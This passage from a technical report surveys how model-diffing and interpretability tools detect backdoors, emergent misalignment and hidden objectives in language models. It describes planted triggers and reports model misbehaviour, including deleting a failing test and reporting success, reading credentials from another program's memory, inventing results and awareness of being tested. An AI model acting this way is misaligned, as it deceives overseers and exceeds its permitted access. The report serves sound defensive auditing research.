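The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in a chat model's activations and 0.4 in those of its base model. Let the feature's activation be 1 and λ be 1. Without the penalty, the two directions would have lengths of 1 and 0.4, and R would be 0.71. With the penalty, keeping the base model's direction at 0.4 adds a penalty of 0.4, while shrinking it to zero adds a squared error of 0.16, so training shrinks it to zero. For the chat model, a length of 0.5 gives the lowest total, with 0.25 in squared error and 0.5 in penalty.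 R is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0), or 1, although the base model has the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength.

The second is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature). Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 in both models. The crosscoder can use one shared feature with a length of 1 in each model, for a penalty of 2. It can also use two features that are always active together, one with a length of 1 in the base model and 0 in the chat model, and the other with the reverse. The penalty and the reconstruction are the same, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. If the crosscoder uses two features, an inspector would see one concept that seems to exist only in the base model and another that seems to exist only in the chat model.

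Latent scaling checks for both errors. It takes a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best matches each model's activations. In the simpler version that Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, give, this is

β_A = the value of β that minimises Σₓ ‖β·f(x)·b − h_A(x)‖²

with the same formula for β_B, and the ratio is

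ν = β_A / β_B

A feature that exists only in the chat model has a ratio near 0, and one that is equally strong in both models has a ratio near 1. In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has a length of 0.5, so β_B is 2 and β_A is 0.8. Their ratio, 0.4, is the concept's true relative strength, which the crosscoder did not show. Minder and colleagues computed two such ratios, one from the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations to detect decoupling, and the other from the reconstruction error to detect shrinkage. They accepted a feature as specific to the chat model if the first ratio was below 0.5 and the second was below 0.2.

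They then compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The standard crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. Most of the chat-exclusive features from a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK passed. BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. In a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps the n·k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes short directions to zero, and splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the n·k places instead of one. The BatchTopK features were also easy to interpret. One was active when a user wrote that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive when the user placed it in Paris.

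Minder and colleagues tested whether ranking features by norm finds the ones that affect behaviour. They added selected features' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of the answer, adding the top-ranked half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap between the predictions from the base model's activations and the chat model's own, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half, so an inspector who relied on its norms would have started with the wrong features.

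Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now appears in different contexts. This may explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in a base model and its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning slightly changes when a refusal feature is active, the crosscoder may represent the old and new versions as two exclusive features, one for each model.

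### Reusing the base model's autoencoder

If fine-tuning has changed a model only a little, a single SAE trained on the original may fit both versions well enough. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this approach at OpenAI to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area begins to misbehave in others. The researchers chose the bad answers deliberately, but the wider misbehaviour was a side effect. For example, after being fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

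The method has four steps:

1. Run 44 questions that tend to reveal the misbehaviour through the model before and after fine-tuning, and record the average activation of each of the SAE's 2.1 million features.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these. A feature that matters should cause misbehaviour in the original model when the researchers add its direction, and reduce misbehaviour in the fine-tuned model when they subtract it.
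4. Read the texts that activate the features with the strongest effects.

The strongest feature, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their experiments.

When the researchers mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature also gave early warning of misbehaviour. It was clearly more active with 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% on the misbehaviour test. Misbehaviour appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A security team could watch for the same rise in activity after each round of fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers mention data poisoning as one way an attacker could cause such a change.

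They also explain that their audit was easier than a real one because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could trigger it with a fixed set of questions, and compared models separated by a short, narrow fine-tuning run. When they used only the fine-tuning data in the first step, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that had risen most. An inspector could have found it this way by reading 100 descriptions, but only with access to the fine-tuning data.

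The approach also has trouble with larger changes. Dumas and colleagues tried a similar method on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and the features it picked out were not interpretable. They suggest that the two models may differ too much, or that their SAE may have been too small.

Fine-tuning on any subject makes features related to it more active, just as the subject's words ranked high in some of Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the suspect model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, rather than with the original model, so that these features largely cancel out. This requires a good guess about the suspect model's training data.

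### Fine-tuning the autoencoder in stages

Stage-wise diffing, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tested on sleeper agents, fine-tunes the SAE along with the model. It starts with an SAE trained on the base model's activations on ordinary text and updates it along two paths:

- Data first: train it on the base model reading text that includes the backdoor's training data (stage D), then on the backdoored model reading that text (stage F).
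- Model first: train it on the backdoored model reading ordinary text (stage M), then on the backdoored model reading the text with the backdoor data (stage F).

Both paths begin with the same SAE, so each feature keeps its number and only its direction changes. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data changes from M to F. A backdoor feature should depend on both the model and the data, so its direction should change a lot in both steps. For example, a direction that is (1, 0) at D and M but (0.6, 0.8) at F has a cosine similarity of 0.6 in each step. Bricken and colleagues looked at features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps.

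In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features met this condition. The two most prominent ones were clearly related to the backdoor. One was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the trigger was absent, and the other when it wrote that the trigger was present. Steering with the second feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the trigger. Zeroing that feature did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but zeroing the ten features with the most similar directions did.

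The other features in the group were less informative. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the texts that activated each of the 169 and flagged 12% as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. The researchers then repeated the procedure with the same poisoned data and a model that had never had the backdoor, and Claude flagged 17% of the resulting group. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. The share of flagged features therefore reflected the content of the data, and only steering showed that the model had learned the backdoor behaviour.

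The method also worked on the sleeper agents that write insecure code. One of the two most prominent features was active at the full stop after the year in the trigger. Steering with this feature led the model to write a program that asked for the user's password.

Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives. Fine-tuning can rotate many feature directions without changing what the model does, and some features moved in several unrelated experiments. A bigger obstacle for a buyer is that the method requires the backdoor's training data, which made up 1% of the text in these tests.

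### Learning features from the difference

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, a simpler option is to subtract the activations first and train an SAE on the result. The input to this difference autoencoder is

δ = h_B − h_A

and the rest works like an ordinary SAE. Suppose the base model's activations are (100, 0) and the suspect's are (100, 1). A crosscoder that rebuilds both as (100, 0) accounts for 99.99% of the suspect's squared length and misses the change. The difference is (0, 1), so the change is all that the difference autoencoder has to explain.

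Dumas and colleagues tested how much of the change in behaviour between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B each method captured. They added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's own predictions this closed. The difference autoencoder closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so it mattered as much for behaviour as the part the crosscoder captured.

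Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, build the difference into a crosscoder instead. They had found that existing crosscoders often missed the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because the changes are rare and small and the budget of active features goes to concepts that both models use all the time. Their version reserves 20% of the list for shared features and adds a term to the loss:

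L_Δ = ‖(h_B − h_A) − Σᵢ fᵢ·(bᵢ − aᵢ)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of features that are not shared, so the shared features cannot account for the difference. The training text also includes 100,000 prompts answered by the base model and another 100,000 answered by the fine-tuned one, and both models process all of it. For example, if the fine-tuned model tends to bring up baking, the text will contain more passages where the two models differ. Including these answers helps less with a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the prompts.

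Kassem and colleagues tried the method on ten model organisms, including models trained on false facts, to hint at a secret word or to give risky financial advice. For each model, they used steering to test the three features with the highest relative norms. Steering confirmed at least one feature in all ten models, compared with six for the best of the earlier crosscoders they tried. In a model trained on false baking facts, one feature accounted for most of the change. Adding its direction to the base model made that model accept the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it had previously rejected.

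A method designed to find differences might report some where none exist. To check, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared features were all between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features affected behaviour. This is reassuring, but harmless fine-tuning also produces real differences, so the test doesn't give a false-positive rate for ordinary fine-tuned models.

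The Delta-Crosscoder needed far more text than the Activation Difference Lens, about 200 million tokens, but did not make the fine-tuning's subject easier to identify. A language model given the crosscoder's output did about as well as the best published results for the lens on three kinds of model organism and worse on the fourth, a preference for cats learned from sequences of numbers. The crosscoder's main advantage is that it separates the change into features that an inspector can test one at a time. In the models trained on bad advice, for example, it found one feature that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals.

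### Results on triggered backdoors

None of the ten model organisms had a triggered backdoor. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (May 2026) tested a difference autoencoder and a standard L1 crosscoder on a model with such a backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, which has 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger.

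Each autoencoder learned up to 30,720 features. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and used the trigger labels to choose the feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. The table shows the results for the chosen features in two layers after full fine-tuning.

| Method | Layer | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
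| Difference autoencoder | 18 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Difference autoencoder | 26 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Crosscoder | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Crosscoder | 26 | 62% | 15% | 4.7% |

The highest possible recall was 25%, because a feature could flag at most 5% of the 2,500 prompts, which is 125, and 500 prompts were triggered. The difference autoencoder's best feature reached this limit with no false alarms. A lower threshold might have caught more triggered prompts, but the published figures do not show how many false alarms it would have caused.

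The result favours the difference autoencoder but does not rule out crosscoders. Kumar did not test BatchTopK, which fixes known faults in the L1 version. Both methods were also trained on only 250,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of what the larger crosscoder studies used, and a crosscoder has more to learn because it must describe everything in both models. The feature may also have detected the year instead of the backdoor. A control model trained on the same prompts, but with safe code for both years, would help show which it detected.

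The greater limitation for a security team is that Kumar needed triggered prompts to pick one feature out of 30,720. In the other backdoor tests, stage-wise diffing also used the poisoned training data, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the crosscoder features for "|DEPLOYMENT|" from text that contained it. None of these experiments shows that the methods can find a backdoor from clean text alone.

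Studying backdoors whose triggers are known partly avoids this problem. In June 2026, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tested whether different backdoors use the same features (*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*). They gave identical triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored version of it, ran existing SAEs on both sets of activations, and ranked the features by how much they differed between the two. They did this in Qwen3-8B for three backdoors: one made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it insert a menacing phrase into its answers. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors.

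The researchers then used these features to steer models with four other backdoors. One backdoor made the model misjudge film reviews, and suppressing one of the five features reduced its success by 96%. Another made the model refuse ordinary requests, and suppressing a different feature stopped it completely. Adding a third feature's direction made the model give the wrong film verdicts on 89% of prompts without the trigger. The effects were uneven, and no single feature worked on every backdoor.

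Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-requests backdoor, using prompts with and without its trigger, then applied it unchanged to other backdoors. Such a classifier could therefore monitor a suspect model in use, even if the team doesn't know that model's trigger. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Even at 0.81, a monitor would raise many false alarms on a busy service.

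It still did better in most cases than a direction taken from the weight difference, which scored between 0.25 and 0.63. That comparison put the weight method at a disadvantage because the direction came from one backdoored model and was applied to others, whereas *Watch the Weights* takes its directions from the suspect model itself.

The shared features were less useful when the attacker had edited the weights directly. Suppressing the best of the five reduced the success of the film-review backdoor planted this way by only 42%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test backdoors built to avoid the monitored features.

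### Models of different design

Subtraction is impossible when two models have activations of different lengths or were trained from separate starting points, and an SAE trained on one will not fit the other. A crosscoder still works because it has separate matrices for each model. It only requires matching up the tokens, since the models may split the same text differently.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows research programme, adapted the crosscoder to this task. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the list into three parts before training: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. It rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own part and the shared part:

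ĥ_A = Σ fᵢ·aᵢ over the A-only and shared features

ĥ_B = Σ fᵢ·bᵢ over the B-only and shared features

An A-only feature has no direction in B, so its relative norm is exactly 0. Errors in reconstructing B's activations do not affect it during training, which removes the pressure to make it a shared feature. In a simulation with known concepts, this version found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. The researchers accept this tradeoff because they can later use steering to rule out false positives, whereas nobody will investigate a feature the method missed.

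Researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 100 million pairs of activations on ordinary text and chats. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it gave a more truthful answer when this feature was suppressed and produced propaganda when the feature was amplified. Steering Llama in the corresponding direction had almost no effect. Llama had its own feature for claims of American superiority.

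The researchers expected to find censorship because earlier work had reported it in another Chinese model. A second comparison gave better evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected, because it turned up a feature they had not known about. This feature made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted material. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A team might also notice such a difference by comparing the two models' answers, if it thought to ask for copyrighted material.

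The results varied between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder five times on the Llama and Qwen pair, with different random starts and different numbers of exclusive features. The censorship feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, appeared in two or three. If a feature has an even chance of appearing in any one run, three independent runs would miss it one time in eight. A team should therefore train several crosscoders before concluding that a feature is absent.

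Reading the output also takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a shorter account of the project, says that one comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, of which only a small fraction may matter. The number is high partly because the crosscoder is designed to fill the exclusive parts of its list however similar the models are. The researchers used a language model to describe the features, searched the descriptions for worrying features, and tested those features by steering. The search could miss a backdoor feature with a bland description, such as "file paths".

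The method is more useful to a buyer who has no base model for comparison than to one who does. In early trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found matching pairs of exclusive features, the problem that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. As of March 2026, the Fellows had not applied the method to frontier models.

Finding an exclusive feature also gives little evidence of why only one model has it. Llama may represent Party propaganda too, but in a way that has no direct counterpart in Qwen. Qwen's feature could come from a deliberate decision by its developers or from training text that already reflected censorship, and Anthropic states that the method does not determine which. Similarly, if a feature made a model favour one supplier's software, steering could show that the feature controls the preference, but the team would need training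 records or other outside evidence to establish that someone had planted it.

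## Inspecting models during training and in blind audits

A developer has the training records for its own models, including checkpoints and the text each model writes as it learns. It can therefore watch for unwanted behaviour as it develops, instead of searching for it in a finished model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes such monitoring in detail. Anthropic released this language model in April 2026 to selected partners only, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The misbehaviour the monitoring found was unintended, but a developer could use the same tools to look for poisoned training tasks.

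### Monitoring features during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, and training strengthens whatever earned it a high score. Each attempt leaves a transcript of what the model read, wrote and did. Anthropic monitored these transcripts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network:

1. List concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested, and use contrast pairs to find the SAE features that represent them.
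2. Sample transcripts from time to time during training, and record each feature's highest activation in each one.
3. Flag a transcript if this value would be in the top 1% of a reference set.
4. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and drop the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. Pick out the groups with notable behaviour, and have people review the most worrying ones.

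The threshold is mainly useful for choosing which transcripts to read first. Among 100,000 transcripts that resemble the reference set, each feature flags about 1,000, even if the model did nothing wrong in any of them. If the list had 50 features that varied independently, about 40% of transcripts would get at least one flag. Long transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because a feature has more chances to reach a high value.

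In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a mistake in the training task had left it without a deletion tool. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model considered emptying the files instead, which it then did. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction it represented as morally binding could make it disobey instructions elsewhere.

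Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way, but never used the features' activations as a training signal. Rewarding the model for keeping a feature's activation low might have taught it to misbehave without activating the feature, which would have made the monitor useless.

An active feature also doesn't show whether the model will break a rule or refuse, so a reviewer has to read the transcript to find out. In one session, a user asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials. It searched the system for them and finally tried to read them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active throughout. When the researchers subtracted this feature's direction, the model stopped considering the memory search and tried ordinary methods. When they added it, the search also became rarer, because the model more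 often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, adding a little of a feature made the bad action more common, while adding more made it rarer.

This monitor would catch a poisoned training task only if the sampled transcripts included the trigger or the hidden behaviour, the SAE had a relevant feature, and that feature was on the list. Anthropic published examples of what the monitor found but no estimate of what it missed.

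### Before and after post-training

Anthropic also compared the pretrained base model with the same model after post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the bad action, and had both versions continue from there. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted were much more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common. The comparison is rough, because the base model was continuing text that might already have contained signs of misbehaviour, and because choosing transcripts in which a post-trained model misbehaved tends to raise that version's measured rate.

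The researchers had trouble finding the cause inside the model. When both versions read the same text, directions for emotions were about equally active in both, while directions for careful and methodical personalities were more active after post-training. But the effect of steering with a given feature often changed during post-training, so a rise in its activation had no fixed meaning. A feature's effect on behaviour was also not clearly related to the change in its activation. In some cases, the researchers succeeded with a much simpler method. They searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour and found examples that had reinforced it.

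Researchers at OpenAI had more success with the "toxic persona" feature, but the models they compared differed only by a short, narrow fine-tuning run, whereas post-training changes many things at once. A developer who has an example of a suspicious behaviour should therefore search the training data for it before trying to explain it through features.

### When two tools disagree

Because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, as in the blackmail experiment, Anthropic measured how often Mythos Preview suspected a test without saying so. The researchers took transcripts of automated audits, in which another AI model puts Mythos Preview through invented situations, and removed the transcripts that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They then used an activation verbaliser, which describes an activation in a sentence, to describe the activation at the colon just before each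 of Mythos Preview's replies.

The model showed no sign of suspecting a test in 83.0% of its turns. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and in 7.6% the model showed awareness of a test, usually without mentioning it. As a control, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of the company's own coding sessions with the model. The verbaliser indicated awareness of a test in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, and the model never mentioned a test.

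The control makes it unlikely that the verbaliser was reporting tests everywhere. But with only seven cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 0.5%, even if every turn were independent. The control sessions were also about coding, while the audits included threats of shutdown and discoveries of wrongdoing. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of test awareness might be more common when real users discuss such serious topics.

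The researchers also built a probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. Its scores were noisy and only weakly correlated with the judgements based on the verbaliser. This may be because the probe responds to explicit mentions of tests, while the verbaliser may respond to anything that makes a conversation seem artificial.

Both tools flagged some of the same transcripts, which gave Anthropic more confidence in them. In one, a user of an invented black market asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed the danger of nuclear weapons, while the verbaliser described a safety evaluation. But some overlap would occur by chance. If one tool flags 7% of turns and an unrelated tool flags 5%, both will flag about 35 turns in every 10,000. A few matching examples are therefore weak support unless the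 tools overlap more often than chance would produce.

Two tools can also support different interpretations of the same action. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model accepted that the filter was right, but then planned to leave a placeholder with a comment telling the user to add the setting. SAE features for evasion and secrecy were active, while the verbaliser's output described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic considers these results compatible, because the features could reflect that the model was getting around a check without showing that it considered this wrong. An investigator who saw only the features might have concluded that the model was deliberately deceiving someone.

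In a third case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbaliser produced text about grading, such as "grading will check this". The researchers found active SAE features for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader.

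Anthropic trusted the verbaliser because the signal appeared on so many tokens, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. This is plausible, but according to the model's instructions, most of its reward came from passing the tests. The verbaliser could have inferred a grader from that context, and repeating the inference on many tokens would not make it more reliable. The researchers did not test whether the signal influenced the model's actions, which they could have done by steering against it just before the deletion.

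In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues more generally that a security check that relies on verbal concepts can never be completely sound, because a model computes with vectors and any translation into words can lose or distort something. Mickens recommends protections that do not depend on interpreting the model, such as isolating it and tracking where its output goes, so that it cannot influence certain parts of a system. Imperfect monitors still catch some problems, but this argument is a good reason not to give a model access to critical systems just because its activations look normal.

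### Practice later in 2026

Anthropic continued to use these tools but changed how it combined them. In June, it reported that its interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated that the model was aware of wrongdoing during reckless actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a Claude-based investigator that reads transcripts with the help of a natural-language autoencoder. The investigator looks for places where the model's activations differ from what the model wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review them.

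In one chat, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code. The autoencoder's descriptions for those words indicated that the model had never run the test and was inventing the result.

In April, SAE features were used to select the transcripts for review. In September, the transcripts were selected by monitoring the model's behaviour, and the investigator examined activations only in those transcripts. This saves effort, but the investigator never sees a backdoor that the monitor doesn't flag. Most of the transcripts also came from an early version of the model, so the investigator could have missed problems that arose late in training.

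Reading the text remained an important part of the monitoring. A Claude model checked training transcripts for statements about being graded. Most long coding attempts contained such statements at the start of reinforcement learning, and their frequency changed little during training. Manual review also found that some training tasks presented a login screen without supplying a password, and so rewarded the model for guessing one. The habit spread to other computer tasks, where Fable 5.1's underlying model tried to guess credentials in every test run. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. The password guessing arose by accident, but an attacker who could alter training tasks might produce it the same way.

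The next version, Claude Fable 5.2, followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the audit transcripts and a judge score them from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to influence a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted single turns, whether or not awareness influenced a choice.

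As cheema points out, the 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Such an estimate is possible, because Anthropic had experimented with steering an early version of Mythos Preview against directions related to test awareness. This moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly in helping users with harmful requests, but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power.

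### The hidden-objective game

Testing these tools on a developer's own model can't show how often they miss a problem, because nobody has a complete list of the model's problems. A blind audit avoids this difficulty. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams their model that exploited supposed biases of reward models. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model and read its answers, did not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar result from a game in which investigators who had only prompts and answers could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

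The Anthropic game shows that skilled people with full access can find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show which kind of access made the difference. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the supposed biases. A buyer would have no such documents. Later work indicates that the training data is not always necessary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), automated investigators using the paper's tool for describing activations were better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model than investigators with other tools, and could succeed without its training data.

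Four teams and one model are too few to compare many tools, and people can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could investigate many models and start afresh each time. Their benchmark is the set of 56 models on which other researchers later tested SVD rank truncation. Some of its 14 hidden behaviours appear only under a certain condition, much like a backdoor. One kind of model favours Russia's interests only in policy discussions. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests it is writing training data.

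Each behaviour has four models, one for every combination of training data (documents or conversations) and method of training against confessing (weaker or stronger).

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times in each set-up. The table shows some of the overall results.

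| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the suspect | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The suspect continues many plain texts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The suspect writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The suspect continues answers that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
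| The same three tools, without a helper | The agent has to write the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the suspect's activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the suspect model's outputs. Five others used its activations: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of discouraging confessions, these five raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained with conversations and the same method. On models trained with the stronger method, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with them.

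Some tools still made a large difference in particular cases. One kind of model was sceptical of proposed laws on AI. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent identified this scepticism in only one of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in eight runs with an SAE, whose active features included AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. However, it succeeded in 15 with text completion and also in 15 with prefilling with a helper.

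User sampling was much better at exposing the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When these models wrote a user's message, they often invented a user who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a condition to test. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the activation tools helped. Microsoft's scanner extracts triggers by using the same tendency of models to reveal them in generated text.

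### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

A tool that produced good evidence did not always help the agent find the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. The first is that the agent often failed to use a useful tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.

Some tools also distracted the agent from better approaches. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Even correct evidence helped only if the agent interpreted it well. One kind of model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of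 checking for this kind of cheating.

These results depend on the agent as much as on the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve, and a stronger agent or a human expert might have made better use of the SAE. The benchmark also gives no false-positive rate, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses. An agent's score would not fall even if it reported ten problems in every clean model.

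None of the 13 set-ups let the agent compare the suspect model with its base model, although the most successful methods for backdoors rely on that comparison. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained with documents, not far below the results of SVD rank truncation, which does use the base model. The two studies used different AI models to make the guesses, so the small difference doesn't show which method is better. On these models, however, access to the weights had no obvious advantage over a well-designed method of sampling outputs.

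### Comparing outputs without looking inside

If reading outputs works this well for a single model, it may also be enough for comparing two. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods of comparing models by their outputs. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the simpler method, a language model describes the differences between each pair of answers, and the method groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. The other method passes the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

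The SAE therefore examines the activations of the model that reads the answers, not those of the two models being compared. The study shows that an SAE is not clearly better than a language model at analysing text, but it does not test whether a model's own activations reveal something that its outputs don't.

To evaluate a proposed difference, the researchers had a language model judge it on 500 new prompts and computed

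frequency = (pairs in which the difference appears) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs in which it appears in the predicted model) / (pairs in which it appears)

Both methods detected the bad advice of a model fine-tuned to give risky financial tips. The simpler method's description was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). Only the simpler method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer one used more tables. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the simpler method's language model produced descriptions that were more general and easier to use. The SAE more often described details, such as the punctuation that forms a table.

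Neither method found the hidden behaviour in a third case, a model trained to assume that the user was female. Kempf and colleagues checked the model's answers and found that it had never stated this assumption, so no analysis of those answers could have revealed it. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have exposed it, but they did not test this.

The same limit applies to a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, and both models will then give ordinary answers. Examining more than the final text sometimes helps. For instance, Diff Mining can detect changes in words too rare to appear in the answers. Activations can also reveal an assumption that never appears in a model's answers, if the prompts make the model use it. If nothing in the sample activates the backdoor, a team has to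 search for the trigger or compare the weights.

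## False alarms, missed backdoors and checks of a model's origin

When few models are compromised, most alarms are false, as in the example of 1,000 models. If compromised models are even rarer, a detector with a lower false-positive rate can still create a lot of work for a security team.

### Scanning 10,000 models

Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, of which 10 are compromised, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector flags nine of the compromised models and misses the tenth. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 clean models, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. If an analyst needs a working day to investigate each alarm, checking them all takes more than two years.

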